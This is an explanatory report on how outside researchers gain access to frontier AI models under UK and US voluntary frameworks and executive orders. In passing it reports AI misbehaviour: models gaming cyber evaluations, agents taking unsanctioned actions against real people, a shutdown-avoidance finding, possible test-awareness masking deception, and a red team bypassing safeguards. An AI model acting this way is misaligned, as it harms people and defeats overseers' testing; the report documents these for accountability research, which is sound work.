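# Outside researchers' access to AI models under voluntary UK and US frameworks

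## What is external access to an AI model, and who needs it?

External access to an AI model means any way for people outside the company that made it to examine the model and the data and records behind it, or to question the staff who worked on it. It ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot to reading the numbers inside the model, the data used to train it and the emails of the people who approved its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers (companies that train and release AI models) mostly keep their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on their own servers, so they decide how much access anyone else gets. British and American policy documents encourage developers to give outsiders access, but as of late 2026 no national framework in either country requires it.

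*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most testers had no more access than ordinary users, while a select few got early or privileged access.

### Who is asking

The word "researcher" can cover three groups of people whose positions differ a great deal.

Government testers work for a state body. In the UK, this is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US body is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, but doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the work.

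Evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test a model or a developer's safety practices under an agreement with the developer. The developer chooses them. They depend on its goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which Brundage and colleagues list as a potential conflict of interest. Several of that paper's authors work at METR or Apollo, so the admission carries some weight. (For the same reason, one might discount a little the paper's preference for private auditors over government ones.)

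Independent researchers are academics, journalists and civil-society researchers whom no developer has selected. Because of this, they choose their own questions and have no obligations to the company, but they also usually have the least access.

### The forms of access

An early paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), divides the access outside researchers might ask for into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and reading the output), fine-tuning (training the model further), inspecting the model's internals, modifying those internals, and "meta", which covers training data, earlier versions and other background information.

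The two authors gathered 66 papers on AI safety in April 2023 to see which forms of access researchers use. Thirty came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture; the other 36 cited those thirty. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied only models that the researchers or their organisation had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers relied on open-source models, five on a developer's paid interface and two on a mixture.

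A count of published papers leaves out projects that researchers dropped because they lacked access, so the authors also interviewed 12 researchers, most of them for about half an hour. Seven, all with their main post in academia, described access as a major factor in which projects they pursued. The proportions are less reliable than the categories, because the interview sample is small and a literature search that starts from companies' own papers will tilt towards insiders.

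Prompting is the shallowest form of access. Computer scientists call it black-box access, because the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. A chat window is enough to find individual examples of a behaviour, but statistical testing needs an API (application programming interface), through which a program can send thousands of prompts. Even then, rare behaviour is hard to catch. If a model answers a certain prompt dangerously once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905), and would need roughly 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some interfaces also report the probability that the model gave to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher can multiply these to work out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear, but the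 result applies to only one prompt, and there are too many possible prompts to test them all.

Fine-tuning access lets outside researchers train the model further on examples they choose. Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough to restore them. The abilities had probably remained in the model, since so little training brought them back.

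A developer can also give testers access to a version of the model with the safeguards removed. This may be a "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse requests, or the ordinary model without its classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class this as black-box access because the tester still only sends prompts and reads replies. That is technically right, but this access is much more sensitive than access to a public chatbot. They note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack.

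Access can also extend to a model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers fixed by training), activations (the values the model computes while processing a prompt) and gradients (the direction in which training would adjust each weight). Full access to these is called white-box access, and partial access is called grey-box. Bucknall and Trager distinguish inspecting internals from modifying them because a researcher can switch off one part of a model and watch its behaviour change without seeing the original values. A developer could therefore run an outside researcher's experiment on its own servers and return the results without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues call a full version of this "de facto white-box" access, though they say that designing a secure and flexible enough interface is an open research problem.

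When these papers appeared, it was unclear how much anyone could learn from a model's internals. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no method of interpreting a model's workings was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety. Another reason for white-box access was that gradients let testers search for harmful prompts far more efficiently than they could by guessing.

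Training data and records lie outside the model. They include the documents it learned from, the developer's own test results, logs of computing use, approval emails and board minutes. Research can fail without them, as Bucknall and Trager show with the essay *Mysteries of Mode Collapse* (2022). The essay explained odd behaviour in an OpenAI model by assuming that the company had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they liked. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the company had not used this method on that model, which invalidated the explanation.

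The last form of access is conversation with staff, from formal interviews to informal chats. After METR tested one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach, because most of the skill in pushing a model to its limits is inside AI companies. Casper and colleagues quote the statement but caution that a developer that helps too freely may steer the test. An evaluator with employee-level access, broadly what the developer's own staff have for similar work, would get most of these forms of access at once.

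The order is rough, because a tester can have a model's weights without knowing anything about its training data, or read every memo without having access to the model itself.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under test, works whatever the system's design, and is easy to repeat. It is compatible with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* on this point, since such access can be necessary without being enough. But the 2024 paper goes too far in calling black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, because customers may get a different version from the one tested.

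### One model, three researchers

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a chat model that employers use to sort job applications. The launch documents state that the model gives no help with biological weapons and does not deceive its users. Three people want to check how the model behaves.

A researcher studying biased outputs might write 5,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores the model gives them. She needs an API, money for the queries and a model that doesn't change before she finishes. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that models changed halfway through an analysis without notice. With this access, she can show that bias exists, and she doesn't need the company's approval to do it.

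She cannot show that bias is absent. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests and still reason in a biased way. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers in just those cases. Nor can she trace the cause of a bias, for which she would want the training data and some facts about the people who rated the model's answers. She could learn more with access to the model's internals. The same paper describes a check for political pandering, in which a researcher tries to train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal representations alone whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. If one can, the model may still not be tailoring its answers, because it may carry information that it never uses.

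Her colleague tests for dangerous biological knowledge. When he asks the public version about a pathogen and it refuses, he can't tell whether the model lacks the information or whether its training or a filter blocked the answer. To find out, he needs a version without refusals or filters, the model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before it answers) and probably the right to fine-tune it. It would also help to know how much hazardous biology got past the developer's training data filters. He needs all this before release, while his findings can still affect the decision. Prompting the public model might produce an alarming answer, but it can't show him the most the model can do. Developers should hesitate to give a stranger this access, so in practice government testers and contracted evaluators do this work.

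The remaining researcher wants to know whether training encouraged deception. This is the hardest question to answer from outside because it concerns the model's history. Prompting can show that the model says false things, but not where the habit came from. Asking the model is little use, since language models' accounts of their own answers tend not to match how they reached them. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described a study reporting that models trained on human feedback showed a greater inclination to avoid being shut down. That finding is much more alarming if nothing in the training data encouraged the behaviour, but outsiders could not find out whether anything had. So the researcher needs the fine-tuning data, the ratings, copies of the model from before and after each stage of training, ideally access to its internals, and some time with the engineers who chose what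 to reward. A reassuring result would need the same scrutiny. According to Charnock and colleagues, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in tests, Apollo raised the concern that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

### Statutes, frameworks, agreements and promises

How far any of the three could insist on what they need depends on the kind of document behind the request.

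A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It can require a developer to admit a tester, name the authority that checks compliance, and set a penalty for refusal. A government framework is a document in which a ministry or agency recommends or invites some conduct, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. A signed agreement commits its parties only to what its wording provides, and some agreements state expressly that they create no legal duties. It normally gives no rights to anyone else. A public promise, or voluntary commitment, is a developer's statement that it will do something no statute requires. Anyone can read it, but outsiders ordinarily cannot enforce it in court.

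Frameworks, promises and contracts get mixed up because one often leads to another: a company makes a promise under a framework, then signs a contract with a chosen evaluator. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually work under bespoke, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. A reader of the promise therefore cannot compare it with the access the evaluator received. Most independent researchers have no negotiated contract, only the terms of service that every customer accepts.

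The weaker instruments may still matter. Brundage and colleagues regard early habits of access and disclosure as "soft law", which shapes what later, more formal oversight can realistically demand. Casper and colleagues are more suspicious, arguing that without clear legal requirements, companies have an incentive towards "cosmetic compliance", a show of cooperation with little substance. The same promise can fit both descriptions, and judging which fits better requires looking at its details.

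### Five questions for any promise of access

A developer might announce, "We will give outside experts access to our models." This statement omits almost all the details of that access, which readers can identify by asking five questions.

1. Who gets in? "Outside experts" could mean a government institute, two evaluators of the company's choosing, or any academic who applies and meets a published standard.

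2. To what? Credits for the public API and a helpful-only model with reasoning traces are both "access to our models". The bias researcher could work with the credits. Her two colleagues could not.

3. When, and for how long? The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who note that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run failed ones. Access may also lapse at launch, although companies go on changing their systems afterwards.

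4. On what terms of publication? A non-disclosure agreement can protect hazardous details, and it can also bury an awkward finding. What matters is whether the developer may remove passages from the report, on what grounds, and whether readers can tell that it has done so.

5. What follows a refusal? Under a statute it may be a fine. Under a promise it may be nothing, or some bad publicity if anyone hears of it, and an evaluator who hopes for an invitation to test the next model has a reason to keep quiet.

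## What do the UK's frameworks say about access?

A developer that refuses to admit outside testers breaks no British law. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* explained in January 2026 that the UK has no single AI statute comparable to the European Union's, and that UK AISI's findings and guidance are not binding. The answer to what follows a refusal is therefore the same under every British framework so far. The answers to the other four questions vary more, and they favour some researchers much more than others.

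### The October 2023 menu

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is the earliest and most detailed British text on access. It appeared on 27 October, five days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the paper was a guide for people reading them. The government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists the six companies that took part: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

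The government called the paper's contents a "potential menu" and left developers to judge which items applied to them. It told readers not to treat any of the contents as "government policy that must be enacted", and acknowledged that some items might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable".

Within those limits, the paper recommends broad access for evaluators. It says developers should let independent outsiders test a model throughout its life, especially before release. Evaluators should have "sufficient time" (the paper gives no number of days) and a secure way to fine-tune the model. Where possible, they should also get versions without safety measures. The paper also recommends access to the developer's internal metrics and to related models that differ only in size or training data, which help evaluators predict how future models will behave. Finally, it recommends access to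 the separate parts of the finished product, such as its filters, because a red team can't find every flaw in defences it can only partly test.

The list covers most of what the biology tester in the earlier example needed. It doesn't mention reasoning traces, but it predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. A more serious gap is the lack of any item for reading a model's activations or gradients. The government worried that models downloaded by evaluators might be stolen, so it suggested that, where security was inadequate, evaluators should work only through interfaces that prevent copying. Bucknall and Trager's idea of running outsiders' experiments on the developer's own servers might have addressed that worry, but the list for evaluators doesn't include it.

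The paper's recommendation on publication is to let evaluators share and discuss their results, with possible exceptions for information that is proprietary, could cause substantial harm, or would have "an adverse effect on competition in the market". The last exception probably refers to competition law, which limits what rival companies may tell one another. A company might still try to apply it more broadly, since unfavourable results for its model could help its competitors. The paper doesn't name anyone to resolve such disputes.

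The headings are instructions ("Give external evaluators sufficient time"), but the text under them relies heavily on "could" and "may". For instance, evaluators' relationships with developers "could be structured to minimise conflicts of interest". A developer could therefore adopt every heading and still have a lot of discretion over what it did in practice.

Under the UK government's proposals, the government itself would receive the most information. Before a large training run, a developer would give the relevant authorities a description of the model and its data, the amount of computing it planned to use, and its reasons for thinking the run was safe enough. Evaluators might receive much of the same information on a case-by-case basis, and the public would get summaries. Developers could also disclose, at release, how long the testing took and what level of access the evaluators had.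 If they all did so, anyone could compare the access developers promised with the access they gave.

The paper discusses independent researchers in a passage about the effects of AI on society. The government wanted "transparent and fair processes" through which researchers could obtain restricted access. It suggested that developers encourage academics, civil society groups and independent researchers to study their systems, and that they not withhold access "based on previous or expected criticism". The last suggestion addresses a weakness of invitation-only testing, where a company can choose not to invite its critics. But the paper doesn't define "restricted access", so a developer could follow the guidance by giving researchers only a few API credits.

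The paper also asks developers to provide ways for security researchers to report vulnerabilities and "receive legal safe harbour for doing so". A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith. Elsewhere it suggests that developers accept reports about bias and discrimination as well as technical attacks, so the researcher comparing job applications would have somewhere to send her findings. The safe harbour might not cover her, though, because it appears in a section about cyber security and she isn't a security researcher in the usual sense.

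### Bletchley and the institute

At the summit itself, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). This went further than the menu because companies had made a commitment, but it was much narrower because the promised access was for government testers. The Bletchley Declaration, an agreement between governments signed at the same event, gave researchers no right to examine models.

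The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) at the summit. An early account of the institute's approach listed three core functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and exchanging information. It planned to assess new models "before and after they are deployed". The second function included "supporting world-class external researchers", which is the closest the three come to independent research. As part of that support, the institute invited academics, companies and civil society in October 2024 to apply for grants of up to £200,000, and its Alignment Project announced funding for 60 projects in February 2026. These grants don't oblige developers to give researchers access to their models.

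UK AISI can't require developers to give access either. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it does not approve or ban models as a regulator would, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out. It has no statutory power to demand a model, see a company's records or delay a release until it finishes its tests. It gets models because developers agree to provide them. AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations".

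Companies can decide whether to give the institute access to their models, which is easy to overlook because the institute is so well equipped. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, far more than its American counterpart. The same article quotes Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", though his government left access voluntary.

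### What the companies agreed at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are the main UK-backed text in which developers make their own commitments. More organisations joined later, and the UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

Companies promised that they "will" assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment. The wording on outsiders is weaker. In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The text gives as examples evaluations by independent third parties, the companies' home governments, and other bodies those governments approve.

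A developer that gave no outsiders special access could argue that it had kept to the wording of that sentence. "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the promise. A company can "consider results" without giving anybody special access, for example by reading a paper that an academic wrote using the public API. "As appropriate" doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and with no independent body to judge, the company usually will. The evaluators and governments are only examples.

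The qualifier "as appropriate" covers the most capable models as well as minor ones. There is a case for including it, since a minor update to a small model doesn't need the same outside testing as a new flagship, and 16 companies would probably not have signed a text that treated the two alike. But if the drafters only wanted to exempt minor models, they could have done so by name.

"Home governments" may matter even more for Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the phrase would ordinarily mean the US government. UK AISI would then count as one of the other bodies, and its place would depend partly on American approval. This seemed like a technicality in 2024, but less so by September 2026, when ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from UK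 AISI until American authorities had tested them.

The sentence on evaluations does not include academics or civil society groups among its examples. Companies did agree to encourage third parties to find and report problems with their models. This helps independent researchers who have already found a problem, but it does not give them a better way of looking for one.

On the summit's second day, 27 governments and the EU separately committed themselves in a ministerial statement to "promoting credible external evaluations of AI models", in the words of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. That commitment does not oblige them to require such evaluations.

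The five questions bring out how little the later texts kept of the first one's detail.

| Question | UK government paper on emerging processes, October 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement and UK AISI, from November 2023 | Seoul commitments on evaluation, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in? | Government bodies, evaluators, academics, civil society and independent researchers | Government testers | Evaluators, home governments and other bodies, all as examples |
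| To what? | For evaluators: fine-tuning, versions without safeguards, related models and product components. For independent researchers: undefined "restricted access" | New models, to test for harmful capabilities | Unspecified; companies consider the results of evaluations |
| When, and for how long? | Throughout a model's life, especially before release, with "sufficient time" | Before and after release, with no fixed period | Companies assess risk before release; no set period for outside testers |
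| On what terms of publication? | Evaluators may share results, with exceptions | Varies: some reports name the model, others keep it anonymous | No rule for outside testers' reports |
| What follows a refusal? | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

The UK's frameworks described access in less detail as companies' commitments to it became firmer. The October 2023 paper covers all three groups of researchers, but no company signed it, so none is even morally bound by it. Companies did make promises at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Bletchley promise was for government testers, and the Seoul promise didn't specify the form of access.

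Nobody has since filled in the missing definition. In May 2026 RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, brought together around 40 experts to discuss what "sufficient and appropriate access" for evaluators, regulators and researchers would mean, and to start on a baseline framework. The government had published a fairly good first draft of such a framework two and a half years earlier. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current approaches as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with "no shared operational definition of access".

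### The bill that has not come

When the companies signed in May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the science department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given that the institute was already having trouble getting access to models before release. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

Later in 2024, a new government planned to make the companies' commitments legally binding and to put the institute on a statutory footing. The two measures would have had different effects, and neither would have guaranteed much access without further drafting.

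If Parliament had copied the Seoul sentence into an act, a regulator would have had to prove that a company failed to consider outside results when it was appropriate to do so, which the company could nearly always dispute. To make the promise enforceable, Parliament would have needed to replace "as appropriate" with a specific requirement, for example that companies submit any model above a stated level of capability to a named body a stated number of days before release.

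Statutory footing means the institute would exist by law, which protects its independence because a minister could not close or redirect it by administrative decision. The power to demand a model would need a separate clause, which Parliament might not include. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* shows how modest a bill could be. The think tank wanted UK AISI to become an independent technical body, and argued that any initial narrow bill should aim to build regulatory capacity and improve scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks to public safety. It saw such a bill as only the first part of the legislation Britain needed.

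No such bill has become law. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026, nearly three years after the Bletchley summit, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it cannot make ministers introduce legislation.

### The case for staying voluntary

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will "work with industry and others to develop them". The institute does not seek to mandate requirements, which is in line with the government's position. The law firm TLT (2026) wrote that month that a new government toolkit on AI risk showed policymakers still favour practical tools over "prescriptive AI-specific regulation".

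The preference is partly economic. The October 2023 paper stressed that safety measures should be proportionate and should not stifle innovation. That is a fair objection to a law covering every company that uses AI, but a weaker one to requiring a handful of very large developers to give testers access. The paper itself said its menu of measures was only for those developers.

A better argument for the voluntary approach is that the science of testing is immature. In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged it "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. Testers could not confidently assure anyone that a system was safe. Testing has improved since, but it still has serious problems. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If Parliament had legally required models to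 pass one of those tests before release, it might have written a bad test into law.

This is a good reason not to require certificates. It is a poor reason not to require access. A statute could oblige a developer to let testers in without saying that the model must pass anything, and an immature science arguably needs more access to improve. (The statute would also have to say how testers must secure the models they receive. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.)

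The voluntary approach has also produced results. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, told reporters for an article carried by The Indian Express that when his team finds a weakness, companies try to fix it and report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. If access were required by law, a company that feared a fine might provide only the legal minimum and send lawyers to meetings. That risk is real, though its size is hard to know. But the voluntary relationship works only as long as the company wants it to.

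Another difficulty is that Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but the institute would still have little power over a model that its developer had not yet tried to sell there. Imposing this condition might also cause a dispute with the US government. In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes this testing as based on "voluntary agreements" with the developers. Narayan said he was very confident that the testing would go ahead, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

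## What do the US federal frameworks say about access?

In July 2023, three months before the British government published its menu, seven American companies promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models. Since then, federal policy has added several more voluntary documents and one binding duty. That duty was to report to the government, and it lasted less than 15 months.

### The July 2023 commitments

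AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet of 21 July, lists the seven companies that made the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A longer White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains the eight commitments.

The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". For every major public release of a new model within scope, they would run a testing programme that drew on "independent domain experts". The programme had to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, what a model can do when connected to tools, whether it can copy itself, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

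That list includes the subjects studied by both the bias researcher and the biology tester from the earlier example, but the commitment doesn't entitle either of them to access. The company chooses its experts and decides how much access they get, for how long, and whether they may publish. A developer that paid three biologists to type prompts for a week could argue that it had met the commitment. The timing is also slightly unclear. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "before their release", but the detailed commitment omits that phrase, although the introduction above it describes testing before release as a duty.

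Independent researchers get more from the fourth commitment, on "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty schemes. Outsiders can usually enter these schemes without an invitation. But like the later Seoul promise on reporting problems, the commitment helps only people who have already found something, and the companies didn't promise not to sue or suspend people for looking.

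The companies also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model in scope, with its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The reports may have been the most useful commitment for outsiders, since anyone could read them. Under the security commitment, however, the companies would limit access to unreleased weights to people "whose job function requires it". That is sensible protection against theft, but an academic who wants to study a model's internals before release would need an exception.

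It is less clear which models the commitments cover. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they list GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every flagship model of 2026 is covered. If the frontier moves as new models are released, these commitments would not apply to a model slightly weaker than a rival company's best. The examples suggest the fixed date, but the text doesn't explain how to measure whether a model is "overall" more powerful.

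Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They accepted a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers models more powerful than the company's most advanced existing model. The change was probably practical, because a company well behind OpenAI might never have produced a model that the July wording covered. The White House announced that Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

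The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No such federal regulations exist, so the commitments still apply by their own terms.

### A duty to report to government

President Biden added a legal duty in October 2023, when his executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the models' weights, and their red-team test results. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, describes these as "testing and reporting requirements". The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

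Officials could therefore learn what a company's testers had found, but they would depend on the company's choice of tests. The reporting duty didn't entitle outsiders to test the model, and academics got neither the model nor the reports.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The companies' 2023 commitments were separate from the order, so the revocation didn't cancel them.

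### What the Commerce Department said about researchers

The fullest federal discussion of researcher access came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and information policy. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a chapter of NTIA's March 2024 report on AI accountability, starts from the position that researchers, auditors and red teams "all need appropriate access", as do affected groups such as workers and unions.

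The agency accepted that the right amount of access depends on the question. Access to inputs and outputs may be enough to check whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Harder inquiries could require parts of the model, its data, or records of how the company designed and governed it. One organisation that commented argued that auditors should have the same access as someone who had stolen the model, since otherwise they could not tell how much harm a thief might do. It also pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in New York. That arrangement was an early version of the embedded evaluators that AI companies began to promise in 2026.

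NTIA identified three risks of outside access. Researchers may face legal claims for breaching copyright or a company's terms of service. Developers may lose trade secrets or weaken their protections against misuse. People whose personal data is in the system may lose their privacy, for instance if a test for bias in lending requires real loan applications. Several commenters wanted a safe harbour to deal with the legal risk. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling narrowed the main federal hacking law, which might help researchers who collect data from websites without permission, but NTIA noted that independent researchers still feared being sued.

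For the other two risks, NTIA saw a need to vet researchers and limit what they could access. This is reasonable for sensitive parts of a model, but NTIA did not specify in the chapter who would do the vetting. If developers did it, they would be choosing the researchers, which would compromise the researchers' independence. A recommendation the agency received from a Stanford University centre has a similar problem. According to NTIA's summary, the centre wanted "mandated researcher access" that depended on the provider's consent, which seems to leave providers free to refuse.

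To get round this, GovAI, a British research organisation, proposed a secure research API with several levels of access, based on how far each researcher could be trusted. The API would connect to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and other resources for American AI research. The National Science Foundation leads the NAIRR pilot, which by July 2024 had awarded resources to more than 80 research teams, according to the White House, for projects that included AI safety and detecting deepfakes. These awards help with the cost of research, a serious obstacle for academics. Like UK AISI's grants, though, they place no duty on developers, and NTIA's report could not add one because it was only advice.

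### The order of June 2026

Concern about hacking was the main reason Trump returned to pre-release testing 17 months after he revoked Biden's order. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software, and gave it only to a small group of partners such as banks and large technology companies. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that plans for a new cybersecurity directive followed that announcement.

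Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets out a four-step process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set a threshold on it.

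2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development.

3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may use the model early to strengthen their defences.

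Whether the process covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers, or any question about bias.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". That date may be much earlier than the public release, which many press accounts treat as the end of the period. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 June, the government's window would run from 30 January at the earliest to 1 March. The order makes no provision for testing during the next three months, when the company might still be changing the model. It is also unclear when the window would open if a company released a model straight to the public. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three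 days would still be within the order.

The agencies need not publish their results. They are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order doesn't define "researchers" or "appropriate". A university laboratory might qualify, but it would have no legal recourse if officials left it out, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights. The government's access is also subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer. Trusted partners can use the model, but their job is to find vulnerabilities in their own systems, not to tell others how the model behaves.

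Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

#### How the signed text differs from the draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled at short notice, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes the leaked draft as saying that developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days, and reports that it contained the same ban on licensing. Gizmodo obtained a copy of the draft, and its *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also describes the access as voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs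 a downsized AI executive order* reported that the draft would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review, but the leaked text doesn't support this.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the draft and signed orders by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14). The signed order also has the agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of the US standards institute, instead of consulting that head directly. The dispute was therefore over how long officials could have a model if a developer chose to share it. Losing 60 days still matters for testers, who often lack the time to design new tests.

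Critics disagreed about whether the scheme was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders called it voluntary and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked the order overall but worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government punish a company it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Both complaints can be right, because a company can legally refuse but may still decide that refusing the NSA is unwise. That pressure depends on who is in office, however, and doesn't help researchers outside government.

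### The framework nobody outside can read

The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers, and they finished it around the deadline at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed the framework was complete, but gave no details of its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report citing Axios.

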